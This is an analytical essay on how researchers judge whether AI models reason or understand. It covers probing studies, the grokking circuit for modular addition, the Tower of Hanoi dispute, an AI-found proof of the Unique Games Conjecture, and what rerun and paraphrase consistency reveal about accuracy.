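For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network on simulated solar systems. The network predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, even in systems it had not seen. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by treating them as ellipses, but Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explains the ellipses and applies to many other problems. Under this law, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

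To see whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law, the researchers trained it a little further to predict the forces on planets. Its predictions were poor. The researchers then searched for the formula that best fitted these predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and got five different formulas. One made the force depend on cos(cos(2.19*m*)), where *m* is a mass, and left out distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities. The five formulas only summarise bad predictions, so the network may not calculate anything like them. But the poor predictions are good evidence that the network couldn't easily use what it had learned about orbits to predict forces.

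Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the network received its data. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate symbols, with nothing to indicate which symbols were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, added noise during training and varied how many past positions the network could see. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² (the share of variation explained) of about 0.998 and the forces with an R² of about 0.9. With only two positions, the R² was 0.999 for the forces and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

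The network that saw 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, even though its representation was less Newtonian. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would do better in unfamiliar situations. Their evidence for both descriptions comes from probes, which show what is easy to read from each network but not what the network uses. Anyone who had probed the 100-position network only for forces would have found an R² of 0.9 and might have called it Newtonian.

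### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a small transformer performs modular addition. Modular addition is like adding hours on a clock, where the count returns to zero at a limit. With a limit of 113, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 − 113 = 13. The network first memorised the sums in its training data and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

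The network had learned to treat numbers as rotations. It represents a number *a* by the sine and cosine of the angle *A* = 360° × *a*/113, does the same for *b*, and combines them using a formula from school trigonometry and its counterpart for sines:

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

For every possible answer *c*, the network then computes the cosine of the angle for *a* + *b* − *c*. The right answer scores 1, the highest possible value, because the angle is zero or a full turn. A rotation of 126 steps ends at the same point as one of 13 steps, so the network never has to subtract 113.

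With only one circle, the right answer would be hard to distinguish from its neighbors, because 14 scores 0.998, almost the same as 13. The network therefore uses five circles, on which the angles grow at different rates. If they grow 40 times as fast on a second circle, 14 scores −0.61 there. The number 78 scores 0.998 on that second circle, but −0.89 on the first. Only the right answer has a top score on every circle, so it has the highest total when the network adds up all five scores.

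Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by removing parts of the network and measuring the effect. They repeated the procedure at different stages of training and found that the general method developed gradually while the network still relied on memorised sums. Accuracy on new sums became perfect only later, as the network lost what it had memorised. Test scores were therefore low for part of the training even though a good mechanism was already forming.

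A perfect score wouldn't identify this mechanism either. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings led networks to learn qualitatively different methods for the same task.

### One picture from two networks

Two methods of modular addition might still give different answers to some further question. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks for which no such question exists. Each network takes the position of a point in a picture and returns its colour. Both produce the same picture of a skull, which shows their output for every possible input.

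One network came from Picbreeder, an online experiment in which people evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the other conventionally, by adjusting its weights in small steps to reduce its error. They drew each unit's activations as a picture, and the pictures showed that the two networks built up the skull very differently.

Kumar and colleagues call the conventionally trained network's representation "fractured", because it splits a single concept into disconnected pieces, much as a badly written program repeats the same code in several places. They also call it "entangled", because parts that should be independent affect one another. The evolved network came closer to having a separate part for each concept. When the researchers varied the weights, evolved networks were much better at changing one underlying concept in the picture while preserving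 the rest. This difference can't be seen in the finished skull image, but it matters to anyone who wants to modify the network or train it further.

If understanding is purely an ability, the two networks are equal unless that ability includes adapting to new tasks. If understanding depends on an internal model, one network could represent its subject better than the other. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that large language models also have fractured, entangled representations, and that this harms their ability to generalise and learn. But their evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture.

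### From a mechanism to the word "understanding"

The most complete explanations concern small networks with narrow tasks. Othello has 64 squares and no hidden information, and the modular addition network has one layer. Anthropic's researchers have since traced circuits in Claude 3.5 models for tasks such as planning a poem and deciding where to break a line. These findings show that larger models also contain circuits, but each finding covers one task, often for one prompt, so knowing how a model adds 36 and 59 reveals little about how it answers a question on contract law.

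Even when a mechanism is fully explained, someone must still decide whether it amounts to understanding. Beckmann and Queloz argue that the modular addition circuit meets the main conditions for explanatory understanding, because it unites many facts under a true principle and extends to new cases. Yet the network works only with a modulus of 113. It can't add hours on a 12-hour clock or answer questions about what would change if the modulus were 112, and Woodward's account ties understanding to answering questions of that second kind.

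Searle would object to the word "understanding" for a different reason. Nanda and colleagues discovered a formal program that accounts for the network's behaviour, and in Searle's view, the more fully researchers explain a network in these terms, the weaker the case for understanding becomes. People who disagree with him about the word can still agree on the prediction that a network that rotates numbers around circles should get new sums right, while one that has only memorised its training examples should not.

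## Reasoning inferred from correct or incorrect answers

An evaluator who sees only a network's answers to its training sums can't tell whether the network worked them out or had memorised them.

The word "reasoning" has two common senses. It can mean a process in which a system works through steps to reach an answer, and a different step could have led to a different answer. It can also mean success in solving problems that need such steps.

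A final-answer score doesn't directly measure reasoning as a process or as an achievement. It records only whether the answer was correct, not the steps that led to it. It is also indirect evidence of the achievement, because a problem needs steps only if the solver has no easier way to the answer. A child needs several steps to solve the GSM8K problem about Cindy's books, but a model that has stored the answer, 17, needs none. Freiesleben's proposal, which defines reasoning through scores on many related tasks, is closer to the achievement than to the process.

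A model's written working is limited evidence of how it reached its answer, because the model can write steps that have no effect on that answer. An evaluator can test a step by changing it and letting the model continue. For example, the evaluator could change the weight of Cindy's history book from 6 pounds to 7. If the model's answer then changes from 17 to 18, the step affected the answer. If the answer stays at 17, either the step had no effect or the model noticed the mistake and corrected it.

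### Right answers from unintended rules

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction between competence (the ability itself) and performance (the test score) to ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

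OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles when it received each grid as a table of numbers, with one number for each colour. People, who saw pictures, solved 73%. But o3 solved only 5.6% when it received the grids as images. The rules were the same in both versions, so the low score can't simply mean that o3 was unable to work them out. Its score on the image version rose to 29.2% when it could also write and run Python code, which it often used to process the images.

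The researchers also asked for the rule behind each answer. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the values that occurred least often and returning the second smallest of them. This rule fitted all the examples and happened to give the right output, although the numbers representing the colours were arbitrary. o3 gave an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27% of its correct grids, compared with about 7% for people.

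The comparison with people is rough. The researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids. If all of those were unintended or incorrect, the human figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be smaller than the reported one. People also weren't shown the colours as numbers, which could have misled them, and Beger and colleagues accept that people might use similar shortcuts if they were. They reply that they are disputing the inference from a high score to humanlike abstraction, which the unintended rules do undermine.

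They don't show that o3 wasn't reasoning. Sorting values by frequency and then by size takes several steps that the answer depends on, and a model can reason its way to a rule that no person would think of.

The written rules also may not reflect what the models did. In over 90% of the cases the researchers checked, the grid matched the stated rule, but a model could produce a grid in one way and describe it in another. When the researchers ran 48 puzzles three times, the overall scores were stable, but a model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases, so one run isn't enough to identify a fixed strategy.

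When the puzzles were presented as images, accuracy sometimes underestimated the models' competence. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the intended rule for 23.5% of these puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 5.8%. In the other format, accuracy overestimated competence.

Models sometimes answer correctly by luck. In *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models*, Bagdonaviciute and Vineet (2025) asked models whether a moving object in a video would reach its goal, and separately tested whether they had recognised the relevant objects. GPT-4o was right 56.0% of the time when it passed all the recognition tests and 54.4% of the time when it failed at least one. The researchers attribute such results to shortcuts, but guessing could explain most of these correct answers, because a model that only guessed on a yes-or-no question would be right about half the time.

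### Changing the questions in GSM8K

Wrong answers are just as hard to interpret. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, turned GSM8K problems into templates to generate new versions with different details. Models did worse on the new versions. Adding one clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer lowered performance by up to 65%. The researchers hypothesised that language models of the time could not perform "genuine logical reasoning" and were replicating steps from their training data.

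Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) responded in *Towards more rigorous evaluations* that research on loosely defined concepts such as reasoning needs confidence intervals and hypothesis tests. On a 100-question test, a model that is right 80% of the time can easily score between 72% and 88% by chance, so a drop of a few points may mean nothing. New versions of the questions can also contain larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder without changing the reasoning.

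A drop of 65% is too large to be due to chance, but ambiguous questions might explain it. If the problem about Cindy added that her French book had a torn cover, almost everyone would ignore it, but if it added that she usually left her English book at home, a careful reader might subtract 3 pounds. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The large drop appeared again, but it shrank drastically once the evaluators removed questions in which the extra detail could reasonably affect the calculation.

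The strength of this result depends on how the questions to remove were chosen. An evaluator who already knows which questions a model got wrong may be quicker to judge those questions ambiguous. Still, the original hypothesis requires the added clauses to be plainly irrelevant, which now looks doubtful for many of them.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Four of the GSM-Symbolic researchers also worked on *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which attracted far more attention. It tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles whose size could be increased one step at a time. A simulator checked every move, and each model made 25 attempts at each size.

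The best-known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing any disk on a smaller one. The largest disk can't move until all the others are on the spare peg. Moving N disks therefore means moving N − 1 disks out of the way, moving the largest disk once and moving the N − 1 disks back on top of it. If M(N) is the smallest possible number of moves, then

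M(N) = 2 × M(N − 1) + 1

The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes 1 move with one disk, 3 with two, 7 with three and 2ᴺ − 1 with N. Each extra disk roughly doubles its length, but the method stays the same.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. Reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy fell to nearly zero as the number of disks grew. Their accuracy collapsed similarly on the other puzzles. Near the point of collapse, the models wrote out less reasoning as the puzzles got harder, although they had plenty of room left to write more. They did no better when the researchers gave them the algorithm and they only had to carry it out. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked "generalizable reasoning capabilities" beyond a certain complexity.

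Within days, Lawsen (2025) published a comment, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen argued that the study had tested how much text the models could or would produce, and estimated that writing down each move takes about 10 tokens.

| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens needed to list them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
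| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

The models had a limit of 64,000 tokens, which is enough for 12 disks but not 13, so failures above 12 disks are not evidence about reasoning. But Lawsen acknowledges that most models collapsed before nine disks. He attributes this to the models choosing to stop early, and cites a replication in which a model broke off "to avoid making this too long".

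Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They wrote it with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials to estimate the accuracy reliably. This shows that the models could state a method that works for any number of disks, but they may have recalled it rather than worked it out, because the program is a standard exercise that probably appears many times in their training data.

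His third and most damaging objection was that the study included puzzles with no solution. In the River Crossing puzzle, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds only three people. A model that correctly said so would have scored zero on those cases.

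In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They defended their main conclusion by pointing to where the models made their first mistake. With eight disks, the models typically went wrong around move 40 of 255, and with ten disks, within the first 100 moves of 1,023. Reaching the output limit or stopping early would leave a list of moves that is incomplete but correct up to that point, so neither explains an illegal 40th move.

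They also ruled out unlucky random sampling as an explanation for DeepSeek-R1's collapse. With random sampling, the model solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine disks. At temperature 0, which removes that randomness, it collapsed at eight.

A constant error rate per move wouldn't explain the pattern either. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 95% of the five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves, then at the same error rate it would get through the first 100 moves of a ten-disk puzzle about 85% of the time. Models usually went wrong by then, so individual moves seem to have become less reliable as the number of disks grew.

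The reply is convincing about output limits, but it doesn't establish that the models weren't reasoning. Someone who knows the method but loses track of ten disks has a problem with memory or care. The models also did no better when given the algorithm, which suggests the same kind of problem, because they no longer had to discover the method. The failure still matters in practice, since a person who needs a thousand correct moves can't use a list with a mistake in it.

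Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, making ten attempts at each setting. In the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently once there were about eight disks or more. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling with as few as four disks. They often made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

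These results make it unlikely that the length of a single answer was the main cause. But an eight-disk puzzle still takes at least 255 correct moves, however many requests they are spread over, and one mistake makes the attempt fail. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the main cause was the length of the whole task or its difficulty.

In River Crossing, the model did well once the researchers used only puzzles that have a solution. It reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which allows a simple routine: two pairs cross, one pair comes back, and this repeats until everyone is across, after 197 crossings. Every actor stays with their own agent throughout, so the safety rule never restricts a move. The hardest case was five pairs with a boat for three, which has very few solutions. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to how much reasoning a puzzle requires,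 which matters when interpreting both the collapse that Shojaee and colleagues found and the success with 100 pairs.

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) generates new puzzles for each test and leaves out any whose solution would exceed the model's output limit. For models that can write 32,000 tokens, its Tower of Hanoi puzzles stop at eight disks. Accuracy still fell sharply as the problems became more complex, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56.21% on the hardest group. Without access to tools, GPT-5's overall accuracy fell by 16.81% and that of the much smaller GPT-5-nano by 43.95%. A claim that GPT-5 can solve these problems should therefore specify whether it could use tools.

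### Simulating a system and finding causes

Even if an evaluator solves all the problems of format, success at one kind of reasoning may not carry over to another. *TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025) gives models the complete rules of a small system and sets them two tasks. In the first, the model simulates the system step by step from a list of inputs. In the second, it sees what happened and must identify which inputs were necessary for a particular result.

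One of their examples is a program that manages changes to software. On the first day, the tests pass and a reviewer approves, so the change goes forward for review. Both inputs are necessary, because the change would stop if either were missing. On the second day, the tests fail and nobody approves, but neither input makes a difference because a change under review can only go on to be merged.

DeepSeek-R1 simulated 96.0% of the steps correctly, but found the exact causes for only 32.1% of the steps where at least one input mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 82.6% and 32.8% on the same two measures. When models without extended reasoning got the causes wrong, they listed too many causes in more than 94% of cases. They could identify which inputs were present, but not which of those were unnecessary for the result.

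The paper's subtitle calls reasoning without causal attribution "just simulation". That wording is debatable, because each state in a simulation depends on the one before, so a correct simulation meets the process definition of reasoning. The second task also requires much more work, and people would find it harder too. A system with three yes-or-no inputs has 2¹² = 4,096 possible input histories over four steps, and a solver who can't find a pattern in the rules may have to try many of them. The results do show that a model's score for simulating a system is a poor guide to whether the model can explain what the system did.

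Holzer and colleagues argue that causal attribution is a distinct skill that models can learn. Llama 3.1 8B's score on the steps where an input mattered rose from 0% to 15.2% after training that included TempoBench examples. But training on general instructions alone raised it to 9.3%. Answers that the scoring program couldn't read counted as wrong, so part of the improvement may come from learning the required format.

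### Proofs of open problems

Evaluators already know or can easily compute the answers to all of these tests, unlike the answers to open problems in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the most famous open questions in theoretical computer science.

In a unique game, every item in a large collection needs a colour. Each rule links two items, so choosing a colour for one leaves exactly one permitted colour for the other. If all the rules can hold at once, a solution is easy to find, because one choice fixes the colour of every connected item. The unique games conjecture states that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell games in which almost all the rules (but perhaps not all) can hold together from games in which hardly any can. NP-hard means that a fast method for this problem would also provide fast methods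 for a huge range of others, which most computer scientists think is impossible. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes the conjecture roughly as the claim that satisfying many constraints can be extremely hard even if a poor approximation is enough.

Aaronson (2026) notes in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof comes with a version for Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. This removes several doubts that apply to benchmarks. The model couldn't have memorised a proof, because nobody had one. It also couldn't have succeeded by choosing the most likely option, as the language models in HANS did when they relied on word overlap. Just answering that the conjecture was true would have been correct but no use. A surface feature of the question can't produce thousands of connected steps that pass a check. The result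 also doesn't depend on a label that somebody might have written down wrongly.

OpenAI's system reasoned in the achievement sense, because it solved a problem that needs a long chain of connected steps and that experts had failed to solve for over twenty years.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, told Aaronson that the AI proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", a way of encoding information so that a test can detect errors. She also found the paper horribly written and full of irrelevant citations. Her description of the code is evidence against the suggestion that the AI only rearranged arguments from the literature. Experts had already made progress, and according to Quanta Magazine, three of them rushed to publish a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof. But human mathematicians also build on earlier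 work, so relying on the literature isn't a reason to deny that a new proof took reasoning.

The proof is weaker evidence about how the model found it, because the steps that support the conclusion needn't be the steps the model took to reach it. Mathematicians also leave out their dead ends when they publish. The model couldn't have found the proof by blind trial and error because there are far too many possible texts, and nobody could build Block's table of conversations for much the same reason. Something must have guided the search towards steps that were likely to help. That is good evidence of a reasoning process in a broad sense, but it doesn't show how much the model planned, how many attempts it discarded or whether its search resembled a mathematician's.

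OpenAI has published little that would answer these questions. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math*, lists the October results as the work of an unreleased internal model, so outside researchers couldn't rerun it or examine its activations. An earlier batch of proofs, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), came with "reasoning walkthroughs", but according to Willison (2026), a language model reconstructed these afterwards from unpublished reasoning. The walkthroughs may be accurate, but they are not a record of the original reasoning.

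The range of problems AI has solved has grown quickly. In August, Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that AI's greatest successes in mathematics had come from questions posed by Paul Erdős, and that mathematicians were studying what made those questions unusual. By October, Fortnow had listed 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science and 37 in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. All these results would be hard to attribute to a peculiarity of one kind of problem.

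None of this shows how the same model would do at legal argument or planning a trip, where no program can check each step, or whether it could list 1,023 moves without a mistake. But failing to list the moves wouldn't cast doubt on the proof, and the proof makes it much harder to treat such failures as signs of a general inability to reason. Shojaee and colleagues suggested in 2025 that current approaches might be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Their measurements still describe the models they tested, but that suggestion is now less plausible.

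One proof shows that a system can solve a problem of this difficulty, but not how often it would succeed. Zvi quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* as saying that the company had also tried other major problems without success before the August release. OpenAI said each August result cost less than $2,000, but Willison points out that it didn't say how many problems it had spent that much on without finding a solution. Estimating a success rate would require that number.

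## Consistency of outputs and what it can show

Most questions people ask a chatbot have no labelled correct answer, and no program like Lean to check the response. Someone asking about a contract or a rash may therefore ask several times and trust an answer that recurs. How much trust that answer deserves depends partly on arithmetic and partly on why the model repeats it.

### What accuracy implies about agreement

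Suppose a model gives answer *a* to a question with probability p(*a*). Two independent runs will both give *a* with probability p(*a*)². Adding this up over all possible answers gives the chance that the two runs agree:

rerun agreement = Σ p(*a*)²

If a model answers 17 with a probability of 80%, 25 with 15% and 13 with 5%, two runs will agree 66.5% of the time (0.64 + 0.0225 + 0.0025 = 0.665).

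The model's accuracy on the question is p(*c*), where *c* is the correct answer. The square of p(*c*) is one of the terms in the sum, and no term is negative, so agreement is at least p(*c*)². This also holds for averages over a whole benchmark. And the average of some squares is never smaller than the square of the average, because the difference between them is a variance. Therefore

mean agreement ≥ mean of p(*c*)² ≥ (mean accuracy)²

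A model with 95% accuracy has an agreement of at least 0.95² = 90.25%. Agreement is at this minimum if the model is right 95% of the time on every question and never gives the same wrong answer twice. Agreement is 100% if the model always gets the same 95% of the questions right and gives the same wrong answer every time to each of the others.

A model's mean accuracy can't exceed the square root of its mean agreement, so if its reruns agree only 49% of the time, it can't be more than 70% accurate. Low agreement is therefore good evidence of errors, even without labels. But even perfect agreement doesn't guarantee any accuracy, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time, as the imaginary Model A did.

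The derivation assumes that each question has only one correct answer. A model asked for a prime number below 10 that picks evenly among 2, 3, 5 and 7 is always right, but its reruns agree only 25% of the time. The derivation also assumes that the runs are independent. Repeating a question within one conversation breaks this assumption, since the model may treat the repetition as a sign that its first answer was wrong. Separate runs come very close to independence. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed five sessions in which a small Llama model attempted each of 500 maths problems 256 times. The model's success rate on a given problem varied between sessions by little more than chance would produce.

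The bound applies to a model's underlying probabilities, which a few runs can only estimate. The imaginary Model B had 80% accuracy but 60% agreement over five runs, slightly below the 64% minimum. With many more runs, its measured agreement would settle at or above the minimum for its true accuracy.

### Choosing an answer by vote

Developers can improve a model's answers by asking each question several times and taking the most common answer, a method researchers call self-consistency. It would correct every mistake in Model B's table, because four of its five answers to each question are right, but it would not improve Model A's answers.

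*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual justification for majority voting. If each run is independently right with a probability above 50%, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the number of runs grows. Voting can also help a model that is usually wrong. Bay and Yearick prove that, with enough runs, the vote settles on the answer the model is most likely to give, so the correct answer only needs to be more common than any single wrong answer.

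The table compares two invented questions that a model answers correctly 40% of the time.

| Question | Wrong answers | Rerun agreement | Chance that a vote over 101 runs is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors scattered | Six, at 10% each | 22% | Almost 100% |
| One common error | One, at 60% | 52% | About 2% |

Voting improves the result on the question with lower agreement and worsens it on the other. Someone who took high agreement as a sign that voting would work would be wrong about both.

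The small Llama model in Bay and Yearick's data was right on about 27% of its individual attempts. Voting raised its accuracy to 45%, a level it had almost reached after 64 attempts. More than half the successes came from problems that it got right less than half the time. For 88% of the problems, at least one of the 256 attempts was correct, but nobody could tell which attempts were correct without an answer key.

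Voting can also make answers worse. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, ran two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, at least 64 times on each of 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains were rarer but larger, reaching 66 percentage points on a single question for Qwen and 70 for Llama. On many of the questions where voting hurt, a model that had occasionally been right by luck became reliably wrong. The share of questions harmed therefore makes voting look worse than it was on average.

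Bahuguna also tested whether agreement between runs could show which answers to trust. When at least three-quarters of Qwen's runs agreed, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Bahuguna doesn't explain this, but the runs may sometimes have agreed on a letter instead of an answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) ran GPT-4.1-mini 50 times on each of 48 science questions from the same benchmark, then shuffled the options and ran it again. Across three orders, the content of the most common answer stayed the same for only 35% of the questions, compared with 56% for the larger GPT-4.1.

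Unanimous answers are also more reliable from some models than from others. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) asked three small models questions about financial reports and checked whether eight further runs all agreed. Qwen3-8B was the most accurate, at 69.9%, and was unanimous on 82% of its answers. But 19% of its answers were unanimous and wrong, so nearly a quarter of its unanimous answers were mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B was less accurate, at 60.1%, and was unanimous on only 36% of its answers, but only about one in seven of those unanimous answers was wrong.

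*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that errors which recur across samples stay as frequent or become more frequent as models grow. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, with variations such as reordered options, irrelevant extra text and translations. According to Bahuguna's summary, the models were right about nine times in ten, and 60% of their errors were highly consistent across variations that kept the meaning. If all of their correct answers were also highly consistent, a highly consistent answer would be right about 94% of the time (90 out of 96), a small improvement on the 90% for any answer. The two models also shared these consistent mistakes 3.5 times as often as they would have by chance, which limits how much asking the second model would help.

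### Rewording the question

Rewording a question should be a harder test than rerunning it, because a model that has only linked an answer to specific wording may fail. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each question, and the answer options stayed in their original order. The researchers took each model's most probable answer, so random sampling did not affect the answers.

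On average, models gave the same answer to all six wordings for about 70% to 85% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases than on the original wording, but their ranking hardly changed. Scores on a benchmark's original wording may therefore be good enough for comparing models, even if they overstate how well the models would do with ordinary users.

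Lunardi and colleagues also compared each model's accuracy on a benchmark with the share of questions it answered consistently. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.51, so more consistent models tended to be less accurate. Among larger models, it was 0.79. The researchers suggest that weak models repeat an answer because they understand little of the question, but acknowledge that this doesn't explain why the most consistent of these models are wrong most often.

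Their table of scores suggests a simpler explanation. Six of the smaller models, from at least four families, have almost identical scores on every benchmark, all between 22% and 27%. That would happen if each model always chose the same option number. Such a model would be perfectly consistent but score about as well as guessing, and a few models like this could account for much of the negative correlation.

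Part of the positive correlation of 0.79 is arithmetic, because a very accurate model has little room to be inconsistent. If a model averages 95% accuracy over six wordings, it makes an average of 0.3 errors per question, so it must get at least 70% of the questions right in every wording. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that larger models have gained a separate ability to handle differences in wording.

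Faghih and colleagues studied 13 models, checking the paraphrases more strictly and using questions without answer options. Two of their four benchmarks test factual knowledge and two, including GSM8K, test mathematics. Average accuracy across wordings usually differed from accuracy on the original wording by less than 5 percentage points, and never by more than 7.3. But results on individual questions were much less stable. The researchers counted a mismatch when the result for a question's original wording differed from the most common result across all wordings. The mismatch rate reached 23.3% for the smallest Qwen 3 model on a set of competition maths problems.

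Another Qwen 3 model had a mismatch rate of 23.1% on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, although its accuracy was the same on both measures. Some of these mismatches may be less serious than they sound. The researchers sorted answers on the factual benchmarks into correct, incorrect and not attempted, so declining to answer one wording and getting another wrong counts as a mismatch. This method also misses some conflicts, because two different wrong answers count as agreement.

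Faghih and colleagues also measured the share of questions that a model answered correctly in at least one wording. In some cases this was about 30 percentage points higher than the share it answered correctly in the original wording, and the researchers infer that the model had the knowledge but failed to retrieve it. That is plausible for some questions, but extra wordings also give a model extra chances to guess. A model that only guessed, with a 10% chance of being right each time, would get at least one of six wordings right on 47% of questions.

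Faghih and colleagues also asked seven models to paraphrase factual questions before answering them. Six of the models gave more correct answers, which they interpret as a partial recovery of hidden knowledge. For GPT-3.5, correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% of the questions, but wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. The model mainly attempted more questions, and a smaller share of its answers were right.

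### Adding an irrelevant sentence

An evaluator can also keep the question the same and change the text before it. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) began each question with a sentence on the same topic, chosen to have no bearing on the answer. For example, they put "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend" before a problem about the number of visitors to Buckingham Palace. The researchers compare this to cross-examining a witness.

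The researchers ran each question 30 times on its own and 30 times with added sentences, and measured how far the distribution of answers shifted. Their cross-contextual consistency score is 1 minus this distance, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They calculated the score without labels, then used labels to check whether answers with higher scores were more often correct.

The table shows how well this score and three alternatives separated correct answers from wrong ones, averaged over 16 models. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

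| Benchmark | Added sentences | Simple reruns | Paraphrases | Model's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
| MMLU (school statistics) | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |
| FActScore (long factual texts) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 |
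| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |

Added sentences did better than simple reruns on all six benchmarks, by between 0.015 on FActScore and 0.079 on CommonsenseQA. On FActScore, however, simple reruns did better on a related measure of how well each method picks out errors. No method did much better than chance on school statistics, where Wu and colleagues found many questions that models answered wrongly but consistently. They attribute this to misconceptions that models share.

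The score compares two distributions of answers and doesn't require either to favour a single answer, so a model that guessed at random both with and without the added sentence would get a perfect score. The method measures whether context changes a model's behaviour. Finding out whether the model has settled on an answer also requires looking at rerun agreement.

Wu and colleagues suggest that a model's internal state contains "a latent representation of its own knowledge boundaries", because answers that stay the same despite the added sentences are more often right. The same pattern could arise without such a representation if facts that appear often in the training text produce answers that are both stable and correct. Popular misconceptions also appear often, and they would produce stable wrong answers.

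### From a steady answer to a belief

Always giving the same answer is not enough to show that a model believes or knows it, though people readily say that it does. Three cases show what else is needed.

A model whose training text repeatedly stated that Sydney is the capital of Australia could answer "Sydney" in every run, wording and context. It would not know what the capital is, because nobody can know something false. It is harder to say whether it would believe that Sydney is the capital. A belief would explain the consistent answers, but so would a stored association between "capital of Australia" and "Sydney" that affects nothing else. To distinguish the two, an evaluator would have to ask different questions, such as which city an ambassador to Australia would normally live in.

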